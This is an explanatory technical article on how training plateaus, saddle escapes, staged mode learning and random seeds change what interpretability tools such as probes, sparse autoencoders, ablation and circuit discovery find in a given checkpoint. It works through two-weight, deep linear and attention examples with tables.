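# How Training Plateaus and Saddle Escapes Affect What Interpretability Tools Find

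## Training runs, checkpoints and interpretability tools

A neural network's training error can stay almost flat for a long time (a plateau) and then drop quickly as the network learns something new. Interpretability researchers study what trained networks represent and how they compute, usually by examining one saved copy of one network. Their findings could therefore depend on when in training the copy was saved and on chance aspects of that training run.

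### How training works

A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. It passes an input through a series of layers. Each layer turns the numbers it receives into new numbers, called activations, and the last layer gives the output. A language model takes in text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and outputs a probability for every possible next token. Most current language models are transformers. Their layers contain attention heads, components that move information from earlier positions in the text to the current one.

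Training adjusts the weights to lower the loss, a number that measures how far the network's outputs are from the right ones. The usual method is gradient descent. At each step it computes the gradient, which lists how fast the loss would change if each weight increased slightly, and moves every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. In practice each step uses only a small random batch of the data. Theorists often let the step size shrink towards zero, which turns the steps into a smooth path called gradient flow. They can sometimes solve for this path exactly.

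A checkpoint is a saved copy of the weights at one moment of training. A run is one complete training from one random start. The seed is the number that fixes a run's random choices, such as the initial weights and the order of the data, so two runs that differ only in seed can end with different weights. Pythia is a family of open language models built for research on training. In *Start Making Sense(s)*, Rivière and Trott (2025) examined nine seeds of its 14-million-weight model at 154 checkpoints each, a total of 1,386 networks that would ordinarily be called one model.

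### A plateau with two weights

Two weights are enough to produce a plateau. Take a network that multiplies its input by u and then by v, and train it to output 1 when the input is 1. The loss is

L = (1 − uv)²/2.

The slope of the loss is −v(1 − uv) with respect to u and −u(1 − uv) with respect to v. Both slopes are zero wherever uv = 1, and these points are minima because the loss there is zero. Both slopes are also zero at u = v = 0, where the loss is 0.5 and the network has learned nothing.

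The gradient alone isn't enough to tell these places apart, so one has to check how the loss changes a small distance away. From the origin, raising both weights to a small value ε changes the loss from 1/2 to about 1/2 − ε². Moving them in opposite directions, to ε and −ε, changes it to about 1/2 + ε². The origin is a saddle point, meaning that the gradient there is zero but the loss can still fall in some direction, whereas no small move from a minimum lowers the loss.

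Training that starts exactly at the origin never leaves it. Training that starts nearby, at u = v = 0.01, does leave, but slowly. Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2013), in *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning*, solved this system under gradient flow. With p₀ for the starting value of the product uv, their solution here is

uv = e²ᵗ / (e²ᵗ − 1 + 1/p₀).

Putting in p₀ = 0.0001 gives the following course. With a step size of 0.01, one unit of time is 100 steps.

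| Time | uv | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0001 | 0.4999 |
| 1 | 0.0007 | 0.4993 |
| 2 | 0.005 | 0.495 |
| 3 | 0.039 | 0.462 |
| 4 | 0.230 | 0.297 |
| 5 | 0.688 | 0.049 |
| 6 | 0.942 | 0.002 |

The product reaches one half at about time 4.6. The loss barely changes at first, and most of its drop occurs between times 3 and 5.

Training starts slowly because the weights depend on each other. The slope for u is proportional to v and the slope for v is proportional to u, so neither moves much while both are tiny. As one grows, the other changes faster. *Convergence and Implicit Bias of Gradient Flow on Overparametrized Linear Networks* (Min, Tarmoun and colleagues, 2021) expresses this as a rate of 2(u² + v²) at which the loss shrinks relative to its current size. In the example, that rate rises from 0.0004 at the start to close to 4 at the end, a ten-thousandfold increase with no change in the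 data or the training method.

The starting weights determine whether there is a plateau and how long it lasts. Starting at 0.001 instead of 0.01 delays the halfway point from time 4.6 to 6.9. Starting at u = 1 and v = 0 removes the plateau, because u² − v² stays constant throughout training and keeps the rate at 2 or above.

Time 2 is the important row in the table for interpretability. The loss has fallen by about one percent since the start, while the product uv has grown more than fiftyfold. Someone watching only the loss could think the network had finished training and failed, but measuring uv directly would show steady growth towards a solution. A plateau that looks like convergence but later ends is called metastable. Larger networks can pass near several saddles in turn and so learn in stages, as *Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics Explains A Simplicity Bias Across Neural Network Architectures*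 (Zhang, Saxe and Latham, 2025) describes. The same architectures can also train smoothly from other starting weights.

### What the tools take in and report

In a network with billions of weights, nobody knows beforehand which quantity corresponds to uv, so researchers have to look for it. They have several tools for this, which *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) surveys in detail.

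A probe is a small classifier. The researcher runs many labeled inputs through the network, records the activations at one layer, and trains the probe to predict the label, such as whether a sentence is positive or negative, from those activations. This gives an accuracy and, for a linear probe, a direction in activation space that separates the two classes. Because a flexible enough classifier can fit almost anything, a careful researcher also trains the probe on random labels and reports the difference between the two accuracies.

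A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is trained without labels on activations recorded at one place in the network over a large body of text. It learns a long list of directions and how to reconstruct each activation as a sum of a few of them. Training penalizes both the reconstruction error and the total strength of the directions in use, so most directions have zero strength on any given input. Researchers treat the directions as features, meaning properties of the input that the network represents, and name each one by reading the texts on which it is most active.

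A crosscoder extends the sparse autoencoder to several sources at once, which may be layers, different networks, or checkpoints of one run. It computes a single set of feature strengths from all the sources, then reconstructs each source using a separate set of directions. Because checkpoints share the same list of features, a researcher can compare the size of a feature's direction across them. A feature whose direction is near zero early and large later may represent something the network learned in between.

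Circuit discovery looks for the components that carry out a particular computation. The researcher picks a behavior and a score for it, such as how much higher the model rates the right next token than a wrong one. Ablation overwrites one component's activation with zero or with its average. Patching overwrites it with the value the component takes on a different input, typically one altered so that the right answer changes. Both methods measure how much the replacement changes the score. Automated methods do this for each connection in the network and discard those whose effect is below a chosen threshold. The remaining connections form the proposed circuit. According to Barez and colleagues, such a circuit typically explains 60 to 80 percent of a behavior.

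The logit lens applies the matrix that normally converts the last layer's activation into next-token scores to an intermediate layer's activation instead. This ranks the possible next tokens at each layer, as if the computation had stopped there. The ranking can mislead when a middle layer stores information in a form that the final matrix does not decode correctly.

The consistency of these tools across repeated measurements also limits what any comparison between checkpoints can show.

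### Readable is not the same as used

Probes, SAEs and the logit lens show that information can be read from the activations, but not that the network uses it. A layer may carry information that no later layer uses, and a probe may rely on some other property that correlates with the label. To show use, a researcher has to change the activation and see how the output changes, as in ablation and patching.

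The information a probe recovers can differ greatly from the information a model uses. *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026) describes a task in which a model has to produce one of about fifty possible values. When the model gave a wrong value, a linear probe on its final layer still recovered the right one 74 percent of the time, against 2 percent by chance. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) reports mismatches in both directions in a vision model that counts objects. In the final layer, probes recovered the count with high accuracy from the activations at the objects' positions, but patching those activations did not change the model's answer. In the middle layers, patching the same positions flipped the answer, although probes recovered little about the count there.

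*Lagged Coupling* (Xun, 2026) covers six sizes of Pythia, from 160 million to 12 billion weights, at eight checkpoints each. At step 1,000 of 143,000, probes already separated the two classes almost perfectly at every size. Xun then pushed the activations along the probe's direction. In 43 of the 48 combinations of model and checkpoint, this changed the answer no more than a push of the same size in a random direction. In four of the other five, the push moved the answer the wrong way.

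These results don't rule out that the models use the variable. Xun chose the simplest possible intervention, a single push at a single layer, and later layers may depend on a somewhat different direction from the one the probe found. The results also don't show when the variable became readable, because the probes were already near their ceiling at the earliest checkpoint examined. But a researcher with only a probe would have found no difference between step 1,000 and step 143,000, while the largest model's outputs went from barely better than chance to mostly right over the same period.

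Failed interventions need careful interpretation. If removing a piece of information doesn't change the network's behavior, the network may have a second copy of that information or another way to reach the same answer.

### Four ways that timing or run can change a finding

Results from one checkpoint of one training run could differ from those of another checkpoint or run for any of four reasons.

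- The structure has not yet formed. Induction heads, attention heads that continue a repeated sequence (after A B C A B they promote C), appeared at roughly 2.5 to 5 billion tokens of training in the models that Barez and colleagues take as their example, so a search at one billion would have found none.
- The structure has formed but is too weak to detect. In small networks that learn modular arithmetic, the circuit that will eventually solve new problems grows during a long plateau in which accuracy on those problems stays near chance.
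- Another structure later replaces it. With further training some induction heads turn into function vector heads, which come to dominate when a model picks up a task from a few examples in its prompt.
- The structure is specific to one run. Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, compared nine seeds at each of four Pythia sizes and found that heads attending to the previous token arise at similar times, but less consistently in the same places.

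A tool can return a null result because a structure hasn't formed yet or because it is too faint to detect, and the distinction depends partly on the tool's sensitivity. In the two-weight network at time 2, a method that ignores effects below 0.01 would detect nothing, while one with a threshold of 0.001 would detect a growing product. A better tool can reveal a faint structure in the same checkpoint, but a missing structure can appear only with more training. If a structure is later replaced, the original finding was correct but stops being true. A run-specific structure may persist unchanged through every later checkpoint of its run, so only a second run can show that it is run-specific.

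### Whether it matters

In *Don't Just "Fix it in Post"*, Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026) observe that most circuit analysis studies a single model and often a single checkpoint. They consider this a serious gap. How serious it is remains disputed, and depends largely on what the researcher is claiming.

Trott points out that for someone who wants to characterize one particular network, identifying the attention heads that perform a certain function may be enough. Whether those heads perform that function in that network does not depend on other seeds or earlier checkpoints. Supporting the claim requires a sound intervention on the network itself.

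A claim about language models in general needs more evidence, and its wording matters a lot. Nothing in the architecture gives the third head of a layer a different role from the fourth, so there is no reason to expect a head with a given number to do the same job in another run. The claim "Heads that attend to the previous token appear after about two billion tokens" identifies heads by what they do instead of by number, and it held up well across Trott's seeds.

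Explaining how a model acquired an ability requires evidence from earlier in training. Removing an induction head from a finished model can show that the model now relies on it, but showing that the ability to learn from context arose because such heads formed takes earlier checkpoints and preferably an experiment that changes when they form. If training will continue, timing also matters for claims that a mechanism is absent, because a search that correctly finds nothing in one checkpoint is weak evidence about the next.

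## Deep linear networks learn one mode at a time

Unlike the two-weight network, which has only one thing to learn, a larger network has many, and the order in which it learns them determines what a given checkpoint contains. For two-layer linear networks, there is an exact account of that order. Such a network multiplies the input x by a matrix W₁ to get the hidden activations h, then multiplies h by a second matrix W₂ to get the output. There is no nonlinearity in between, so the network can compute only what the single matrix W₂W₁ could. Training is still nonlinear because each layer's gradient depends on the other layer's weights.

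### The mode equation

Saxe and colleagues assume whitened inputs, meaning that the input coordinates are uncorrelated and all have variance one. Everything the network can learn then sits in one matrix C, which holds the average product of each output coordinate with each input coordinate. A singular value decomposition writes C as a sum:

C = s₁u₁v₁ᵀ + s₂u₂v₂ᵀ + s₃u₃v₃ᵀ + …

Each term is a mode. The vector v is a pattern in the input, u is the associated pattern in the output, and the singular value s is the strength of the association. Different modes have perpendicular input patterns and perpendicular output patterns. Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2018), in *A mathematical theory of semantic development in deep neural networks*, illustrate this with a small data set of living things. One mode separates animals from plants. Its v is positive for the canary and the salmon and negative for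 the oak and the rose, and its u is positive for "can move". A weaker mode separates the bird from the fish.

Up to a constant, the loss is half the sum of the squared entries of C − W₂W₁. Gradient flow changes the weights according to

dW₁/dt = W₂ᵀ(C − W₂W₁) and dW₂/dt = (C − W₂W₁)W₁ᵀ.

In general these equations tie every weight to every other. They come apart if the starting weights already line up with the modes and are balanced, so that both layers carry each mode equally strongly. Give each mode its own direction r in the hidden layer, with all these directions perpendicular and of length one. The first layer turns the input pattern v into activity along r with gain √a, and the second turns activity along r into the output pattern u, again with gain √a. The whole network then has strength a for that mode. Putting this into the equation for W₁ gives d√a/dt = √a(s − a), in which no other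 mode appears. Since da/dt = 2√a · d√a/dt,

da/dt = 2a(s − a).

The factor a makes the start slow and the factor s − a brings growth to a stop at a = s. With a₀ for the starting strength, the solution is an S-shaped curve,

a(t) = s / (1 + (s/a₀ − 1)e⁻²ˢᵗ),

which reaches half its final height at t = ln(s/a₀ − 1)/(2s). With s = 1 this is the product uv of the two-weight network.

Up to a logarithmic factor, a mode's learning time is inversely proportional to its strength in the data, so stronger modes are learned first. This ordering comes from having two layers. In a linear network with a single weight matrix, every mode approaches its final strength along the same exponential curve, 1 − e⁻ᵗ, so strong and weak modes are learned at the same time.

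### Three modes at seven checkpoints

Three modes with s = 4, 2 and 1, all starting at a₀ = 0.001, have half-rise times of 1.04, 1.90 and 3.45. Because the inputs are whitened, the hidden activity along a mode's direction has variance a, so the mode's share of the total variance is its a divided by the sum of the three a values.

| Time | a (s = 4) | a (s = 2) | a (s = 1) | Loss | Third mode's share of variance | Components needed for 95% of variance |
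|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.001 | 10.49 | 33% | 3 |
| 0.5 | 0.054 | 0.007 | 0.003 | 10.27 | 4.2% | 2 |
| 1.0 | 1.71 | 0.053 | 0.007 | 5.01 | 0.4% | 1 |
| 1.4 | 3.79 | 0.24 | 0.016 | 2.06 | 0.4% | 2 |
| 2.0 | 4.00 | 1.20 | 0.052 | 0.77 | 1.0% | 2 |
| 3.0 | 4.00 | 1.98 | 0.29 | 0.25 | 4.6% | 2 |
| 5.0 | 4.00 | 2.00 | 0.96 | 0.001 | 14% | 3 |

Principal component analysis ranks directions in activation space by variance, and the last column shows how many of them a researcher would keep to cover 95 percent of it. No mode ever gets weaker, but by this count the representation shrinks from three dimensions to one and then grows back to three. The third mode's strength rises sixteenfold between time 0 and time 1.4, while its share of the variance falls from a third to 0.4 percent because the first mode grows so much faster. Any method based on reconstructing the activations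 well has the same problem. At time 1.4, a sparse autoencoder could leave out the third mode entirely and lose only 0.4 percent of the variance.

A linear probe, by contrast, can recover the third mode's pattern even while the mode is weak. The activity along the mode's direction is √a times the amount of the pattern v₃ in the input. At time 1.4 that factor is 0.127, so a probe with a weight of 7.9 on this direction recovers the pattern exactly. Without noise, a probe would succeed just as well at time 0, when the network has learned nothing. With noise, its success depends on the mode's strength. If measurement adds noise of variance 0.016 in every direction, the best linear probe explains about 6 percent of the pattern's variation at time 0, 50 percent at time 1.4 and 98 percent at the end. A penalty on large probe weights has the same effect as such noise. So two researchers who probe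 the same checkpoint can disagree about whether the third mode is there simply because one penalized large weights more heavily.

Ablation more closely reflects what the network does with the mode at each checkpoint. Removing the third direction at time 1.4 raises the loss by 0.016, less than one percent of the loss at that point. Removing it after training raises the loss by 0.5.

A checkpoint taken between two modes can also make a wrong prediction that the fully trained network does not. In the data on living things, the canary can fly and the salmon cannot. A network that has learned to separate animals from plants but not birds from fish gives the same output for both, and the output that minimizes its squared error is one half. Its prediction that the salmon can fly therefore rises from zero towards one half, then falls back to zero as the network learns the bird-fish mode. Saxe and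 colleagues call this an illusory correlation and prove that it never occurs in a linear network with one weight matrix.

### What the seed changes

Any perpendicular set of hidden directions r gives the same mode equation, outputs and loss curve. In this setting, the seed determines which set a run starts with, and gradient flow doesn't change that set during training.

Suppose the network has three hidden neurons. In run A, each mode happens to have a neuron to itself. In run B, the first two directions sit at 45 degrees to the neurons, so neurons 1 and 2 each carry half of both modes. The finished networks compute the same function. In run A, switching off neuron 1 raises the loss by 8 and switching off neuron 2 raises it by 2, while in run B switching off either one raises it by 4.5. A researcher with run A would report one important neuron that detects the first pattern and a less important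 one that detects the second, but no neuron in run B fits either description.

Properties that a rotation doesn't change are the same in both runs. Each run has one direction for the first mode, with variance 4, and removing that direction (instead of a neuron) raises the loss by 8. The direction's coordinates differ between runs, so a probe trained on run A will fail on run B until someone works out the rotation between them. The dot products between the hidden activations of different inputs are also the same in both runs. Neuroscientists collect these in a table called a similarity matrix.

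Saxe and colleagues checked this by simulating pairs of networks. Two networks that started from different small random weights ended with very different individual neurons but nearly identical similarity matrices. Two that started from large random weights differed in both, even though they had also learned the same input-output function.

With random weights, the seed also affects the starting strengths, which shifts the timing. The shift is small because the timing depends on the logarithm of a₀. Doubling a₀ brings the half-rise forward by 0.09 for the mode with s = 4 and by 0.35 for the one with s = 1, which isn't enough to change the order in the example. But the order can change when modes have nearly equal strength. A mode with s = 0.95 overtakes one with s = 1 if its starting value is about a third larger, so a claim about which of them comes first may not hold across runs.

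### The same function with a different inside

The rotation result depends on balanced weights. Replacing W₁ with QW₁ and W₂ with W₂Q⁻¹ leaves their product unchanged for any invertible matrix Q, which need not be a rotation. If Q stretches the third mode's direction fourfold, that mode's variance in the finished example rises from 1 to 16 and its share from 14 percent to 73 percent, but the outputs stay the same. The variance shares in the table are informative about the function only because both layers contribute equally.

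Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025), in *Not all solutions are created equal*, derived all the optimal solutions for two-layer linear networks. Among those with the smallest total squared weights, the hidden representation is unique up to a rotation, and the training data determine its similarity matrix. The same is true of solutions that minimize the size of the hidden activations together with the second layer's weights, although their similarity matrix is generally different. Without such a constraint, the hidden layer can look like almost anything. The researchers chose weights that made the hidden activations of the training items draw the outline of an elephant while keeping the outputs correct. Unconstrained solutions can also pass irrelevant parts of the input into the hidden layer and cancel them in the second layer, so a probe could find information in the hidden layer that has no effect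 on the output.

This makes methods that compare networks less reliable. One common method tests how well a linear regression can predict one network's activations from another's. Braun and colleagues found that the score depended mainly on which kind of solution each network had, and only slightly on whether the two computed the same function. An unconstrained representation keeps more of the input, so it predicts other networks' representations well regardless of what those networks compute. Correlations between similarity matrices varied unpredictably whenever one of the networks was unconstrained. A decoder fitted to one solution soon failed as the researchers moved the weights through other equally good solutions.

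Requiring robustness to noise in the weights rules out these strange solutions, but requiring good performance on new data or robustness to noise in the inputs does not. The hidden activations multiply any error in W₂, and W₂ multiplies any error in W₁, so noise does the least damage when the hidden activations and W₂ are both small. That condition determines the similarity matrix.

Nonlinear networks can have this freedom too. Braun and colleagues reshaped the hidden activations of a network that sets negative activations to zero, trained on handwritten digits, without changing any of its classifications on the training set. But they found that solution with a separate optimization designed to find it. Their theory describes which solutions exist, but not which ones ordinary training reaches. Training from small starting weights leads close to the smallest-weight solutions, where the similarity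 matrix is trustworthy. The pair of networks with large starting weights shows that ordinary training can also reach other solutions.

### Saddles of increasing rank

In the mode equation, a does not change when it equals 0 or s. Three modes therefore give eight combinations at which the gradient is zero. The combination with all three modes learned is a minimum, and the other seven are saddle points. Training from small weights passes near three of these saddle points, with zero, one and two modes learned, at losses of 10.5, 2.5 and 0.5. At these points the matrix W₂W₁ has rank 0, 1 and 2 respectively, where rank is the number of independent patterns that a matrix passes on. On the rank 1 plateau, even a network with hundreds of hidden neurons computes a function that a network with one hidden neuron could compute.

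These plateaus are hardly visible in the table because the second mode starts rising before the first one finishes, so the loss curve bends instead of going flat. A smaller a₀ separates the rises, because the wait before each one grows with ln(1/a₀) while the time a mode takes to rise from 10 to 90 percent stays at ln(81)/(2s). With a₀ at one billionth, the half-rise times move to 2.8, 5.4 and 10.4, and the loss stays near 2.5 for well over one unit of time between the first two rises.

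In *Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics in Deep Linear Networks*, Jacot, Ged and colleagues (2021) asked whether this picture holds with more layers, other loss functions and random starting weights. They proved that it does for the first step. As the starting weights shrink to zero, gradient flow leaves the saddle at the origin along a path on which the network behaves as if it had one neuron per layer, and it arrives near a saddle of rank 1. This result holds with certainty for networks of two or three weight matrices and with probability at least one half for deeper ones. The later steps are a conjecture, supported by simulations, because training might approach the next saddle from an unlucky direction. If the conjecture is right, all runs with small enough starting weights follow the same path, up to a rotation. Depth also makes the length of the first plateau far more sensitive to the size of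 the starting weights. Halving them adds a fixed amount of time with two weight matrices, but roughly doubles the plateau's length with three and quadruples it with four.

Larger starting weights can remove the plateaus, as they did with two weights. Jacot and colleagues found that wide networks with large starting weights begin training close to a minimum and far from every saddle. In this lazy regime, the loss falls smoothly, internal features hardly change, and training is not biased toward low-rank solutions. They tested the difference by training networks to fill in a 30-by-30 matrix of rank 1 from a fifth of its entries. Networks with small starting weights recovered the missing entries almost perfectly, while those in the lazy regime did no better than guessing zero everywhere.

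In the whitened case, training adds modes and never removes them. *Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics in Diagonal Linear Networks* (Pesme and Flammarion, 2023) drops the whitening assumption for a simpler network, in which each input has its own pair of weights, as in the two-weight example, and the output is the sum. The paper proves which saddles training visits and in what order, and shows that a learned coefficient can return to zero. In one example with two inputs, the correct coefficients are −0.2 and 2. Training goes from (0, 0) to (0.2, 0), then to (0, 1.6), and finally to (−0.2, 2). The two inputs are correlated, so the first initially stands in for the second and gets a positive coefficient. Its coefficient falls to zero once the network uses the second input, and later becomes negative. A researcher with a checkpoint from the first plateau would correctly report that the network relies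 on the first input and that the effect is positive, but neither would be true at the next plateau, and by the end of training the effect would be negative.

### Directions settle before the loss moves

The mode equation assumes that the starting weights already line up with the data, which random weights don't. Saxe and colleagues nevertheless found in simulations that the formula is a good approximation for small random starting weights. Later work explains that this happens because the directions line up first, while the weights are still tiny.

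Atanasov, Bordelon and Pehlevan (2021) named this effect silent alignment in *Neural Networks as Kernel Learners*. For a network with one output and a target of strength s, they found that the weights turn towards the right direction in a time of about 1/s. The loss starts to fall at about ln(s/σ²)/s, where σ² is the variance of the initial weights. Only the second time depends on σ, so smaller initial weights lengthen the gap without delaying the alignment. They saw the same separation in some nonlinear networks on whitened images.

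Martin, Bach and Biroli (2026), in *Silent Alignment in Two-Layer Linear Networks*, extend this to networks that learn many modes at once. They start one layer at zero and the other at a random orientation with a small overall size ρ. While the weights are small, training amplifies each mode's part of W₂W₁ by a factor of roughly e²ˢᵗ. If the first two modes have s = 4 and s = 2, the first gains on the second by a factor of about 55 in one unit of time, however small the initial weights were. This is enough to turn the network's leading direction towards the first mode. But to become large enough to affect the loss, a mode has to grow from size ρ to size 1, which takes time ln(1/ρ)/(2s) and so takes longer when the initial weights are smaller.

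During the first plateau, a tool that measures size and one that measures direction give different results on the same checkpoint. Hidden variance and ablation effects are close to zero, but a researcher who first rescales the activations to a standard size can already find the directions that the finished network will use. Martin and colleagues conclude that "the loss alone is a poor clock" for feature learning.

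Their results also show that staged learning need not leave steps in the loss. With a few dozen dimensions, the loss falls in steps. As the numbers of inputs, hidden neurons and outputs grow together, the singular values crowd closer and the steps merge into a smooth decline. The network still learns the modes in strict order, from the largest singular value to the smallest. At time c·ln(1/ρ), it has learned every mode with a singular value above 1/(2c) and almost nothing of the rest, unless it runs out of hidden neurons first. Crowding also slows the alignment. When there is a clear gap in strength between two groups of modes, the error in separating them shrinks exponentially, but without a gap it is only guaranteed to shrink in proportion to 1/t.

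Martin and colleagues point out that the early amplification should not need whitened inputs, because the terms involving correlations between inputs are negligible while the weights are small. Atanasov and colleagues show that afterwards, however, correlated inputs force the directions to keep turning while the loss falls, so an early checkpoint is a less reliable guide to the final directions.

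### Noise from random batches

All these results concern gradient flow, which leaves out the noise from random batches. In *Stochastic Gradient Descent in the Saddle-to-Saddle Regime of Deep Linear Networks*, Corlouer, Semler and colleagues (2026) add this noise to the mode equation. They assume that the weights stay balanced and aligned, and test the predictions on networks where this is only approximately true.

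The network still learns the modes in order of strength, usually more slowly. For two layers and error-free training targets, the variance of the noise along a mode is proportional to a²(s − a)². It is negligible when the mode is absent, peaks at the half-rise point, a = s/2, and vanishes when learning is complete. In deeper networks the peak comes somewhat later, but still before the mode is complete. Corlouer and colleagues suggest using the peak to predict when a network will finish learning a feature, but it would be of little use during a plateau. For the third mode at time 1.4, the noise given by the formula is 0.4 percent of its eventual peak, so it is no easier to detect than the mode itself. The timing is also rough. In one experiment, training took about 200 units of time to learn all the modes, while a simulation of their equation took 30.

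If the training targets contain errors, each mode's strength keeps fluctuating around a value close to s even after the loss has levelled off, with a variance proportional to the learning rate divided by the batch size. Two late checkpoints of one run can therefore give slightly different strengths for the same mode, even though the network has nothing left to learn.

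## When nonlinear networks also learn in stages

Practical networks have nonlinearities between their layers, so no single matrix describes what they compute, and the mode equation doesn't apply. They can still learn in stages, which Zhang and colleagues describe by counting units instead of modes. A unit is a neuron in a fully connected layer, a kernel (a small filter that slides across an image) in a convolutional layer, or a head in an attention layer. On each plateau, a network that learns this way computes a function that a much narrower network of the same type could compute. Each escape brings one or a few more units into use.

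The effect of an extra unit depends on the architecture. In a linear network, it raises the rank by one. Many networks use the ReLU nonlinearity, which keeps positive values and replaces negative ones with zero. In a network with one hidden layer of ReLU neurons, the output consists of straight pieces, and an extra neuron adds a kink where the slope changes.

### Narrow solutions inside wide networks

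Suppose a network with one hidden neuron has trained until its gradient is zero, and some loss remains because one neuron is too few for the task. A network with two hidden neurons can compute the same function if both neurons copy the original's incoming weights and split its outgoing weight v into γv and (1 − γ)v. The errors are then the same as before. The gradient for each outgoing weight depends only on the errors and the neuron's activation, so it is still zero. The gradient for each neuron's incoming weights is the original gradient multiplied by γ or 1 − γ, which is also zero. The wider network is therefore stuck at the narrower network's solution, even though its second neuron could reduce the loss.

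Another way to add a unit is to set all its weights to zero, which works if it then outputs zero. Fukumizu and Amari described both constructions in 2000 for fully connected networks. Zhang and colleagues extend them to convolutional and attention layers, and add versions for ReLU and linear units in which the new unit can be a rescaled copy of an old one or a combination of several. The points that training visits in their simulations all contain either zero-weight units or units added in these newer ways. Under mild conditions, such points are saddles, not local minima.

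The other ingredient is the invariant manifold, a set of weight settings that gradient flow cannot leave. Two neurons with identical weights receive identical gradients, so they stay identical. A neuron whose incoming and outgoing weights are all zero stays at zero. If two ReLU neurons have proportional weights, those weights stay proportional. In each case, the network keeps behaving as if it had fewer units.

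These manifolds connect the saddles. At one saddle, a single neuron is in use and the rest have zero weights. If one of the idle neurons is given small nonzero weights, gradient flow can change it and the neuron already in use, but the others stay at zero. The network therefore trains exactly as a two-neuron network would and converges to a two-neuron solution, which is the next saddle.

Random starting weights disturb every idle neuron at once, so training starts near these manifolds but not on them. It follows them closely only if one disturbance outgrows the rest. Zhang and colleagues found that the data or the starting weights can cause this.

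### When the data set the order

In a two-layer linear network with small weights, every neuron's component along mode k grows in proportion to eˢᵗ, with s the strength of that mode. Starting from size ε, the strongest mode needs time ln(1/ε)/s₁ to reach size 1. By then the second mode has grown to about

ε^(1 − s₂/s₁).

With starting weights of ε = 0.001 and a second mode half as strong as the first, the second mode reaches only 0.03 times the size of the first. The weights are then close to rank one, and training passes near the rank-one saddle. If the second mode is 90 percent as strong, it is already half the size of the first, and training does not come close to that saddle. Reducing the relative size to 0.03 in this case would take starting weights of about 10⁻¹⁵.

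Here the network learns different directions at different stages, and all neurons go through each stage together. Every neuron turns towards the first mode, and the random seed affects only how much of that mode each neuron carries. Ablating single neurons is therefore a poor way to find the mode.

### When the initial weights set the order

Attention heads behave differently because a head multiplies more weights together. Its query and key weights determine how strongly one position attends to another, and its value weights determine what information moves. Zhang and colleagues analyze linear self-attention, which omits the softmax step that turns attention scores into proportions. The output of a head is then proportional to the product of all three sets of weights, so each set grows at a rate given by the product of the other two. While the weights are small, growth resembles

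dv/dt = v², with the solution v(t) = 1/(1/v₀ − t).

Two heads that start at 0.010 and 0.009 develop as follows.

| Time | Head A | Head B | A divided by B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.010 | 0.009 | 1.1 |
| 50 | 0.020 | 0.016 | 1.2 |
| 90 | 0.10 | 0.047 | 2.1 |
| 99 | 1.0 | 0.083 | 12 |

Under exponential growth, the ratio would have stayed at 1.1. Here the larger head grows faster relative to its size, so its lead keeps widening. If both starting values were ten times smaller, the final ratio would be 112. Zhang and colleagues derive the same pattern for the full two-layer model, under an assumption about the data. When the first unit reaches size 1, all the others are still about as small as ε. The remaining units then compete in the same way to learn what the first one has not.

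The seed can therefore determine which head takes a role. If head B had started at 0.011, it would have taken the role instead. This could help explain why the heads that attend to the previous token did not always form in the same places across Trott's Pythia seeds. But Pythia has many layers and ordinary attention, so the result for linear attention is only a candidate explanation.

This kind of staging is easier to study with ablation. A single head carries what the network learned in the first stage, so removing that head has a large effect.

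### Changing the width, the data and the starting weights

The two causes lead to different predictions, which Zhang and colleagues tested in simulations of linear networks and linear self-attention. They used three modes whose strengths follow a power law, for example in the ratio 1 : 1/2 : 1/3.

Adding neurons to the linear network hardly changed its loss curve, because the data determine the gaps between modes. Adding heads to the attention model shortened its plateaus, because with more randomly initialized heads, the largest starting values lie closer together. The first head to learn therefore has a smaller lead over the next.

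When all three modes were equally strong, the linear network kept only its initial plateau and then learned all three together. The attention model still learned in stages, with shorter plateaus, because its heads started from different values.

As the random starting weights were made larger, the plateaus in both models gradually shortened. With intermediate starting weights, the plateaus were faint, but the networks still learned roughly from simple to complex.

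The simulations also separate starting near a saddle from starting near an invariant manifold, which usually occur together. Zhang and colleagues initialized a linear network with large, low-rank weights plus a small perturbation. The loss fell immediately because there was no saddle nearby, and the plateaus came later. When the initial rank was exactly what the task needed, the loss fell exponentially with no plateau. This network still ended with the low-rank weights typical of feature learning, although exponential loss curves are often taken as a sign of lazy learning.

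Tanh networks don't always learn in stages, even when their weights start small. Near zero, tanh(x) is almost equal to x, so the weights first become rank one, just as in a linear network. But once the input to a tanh neuron is large, doubling it doesn't double the output. Neurons with proportional weights therefore don't stay proportional as the weights grow, and nothing keeps the network near a one-neuron solution. Zhang and colleagues conclude that tanh networks probably do not move from saddle to saddle in general. Replacing tanh(x) with x·tanh(x), which behaves like x² near zero, restored the stages.

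The saddles and manifolds exist in deep networks too, but the analysis of how training moves between them covers only two layers. Zhang and colleagues conjecture that the same rule holds for each layer of a deeper network, with the layer separating directions if a unit's output is linear in its own weights and separating units if it is quadratic. It is also unknown whether their list of saddles is complete. If it were, a researcher could infer from any plateau at a saddle that the network was computing something a narrower network could compute.

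### How long the first plateau lasts

Whether a checkpoint falls before or after the first escape depends on the plateau's length. In *A Theory of Saddle Escape in Deep Nonlinear Networks*, Rawal and DeWeese (2026) derive this length for fully connected networks of any depth with a single output. Their result covers smooth nonlinearities that pass through the origin with positive slope, including tanh, GELU and SiLU. In their setup, the first r layers start with small weights of size ε, and the rest start with weights of ordinary size.

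The reason for the law is visible in a chain with one weight per layer. The gradient for each small weight contains the product of the other r − 1 small weights. If all the small weights have the same size w and the other layers multiply to 1, then near the saddle

dw/dt = Γwʳ⁻¹,

where Γ measures how strongly the target correlates with the input. Solving this equation shows how the escape time grows as ε shrinks. It stays roughly constant for r = 1, grows like log(1/ε) for r = 2, and grows like ε^−(r−2) for r = 3 or more. The table gives the time the chain needs to reach w = 0.1 when Γ = 1.

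| Small layers (r) | ε = 0.01 | ε = 0.001 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.09 | 0.10 |
| 2 | 2.3 | 4.6 |
| 3 | 90 | 990 |
| 4 | 4,950 | 499,950 |

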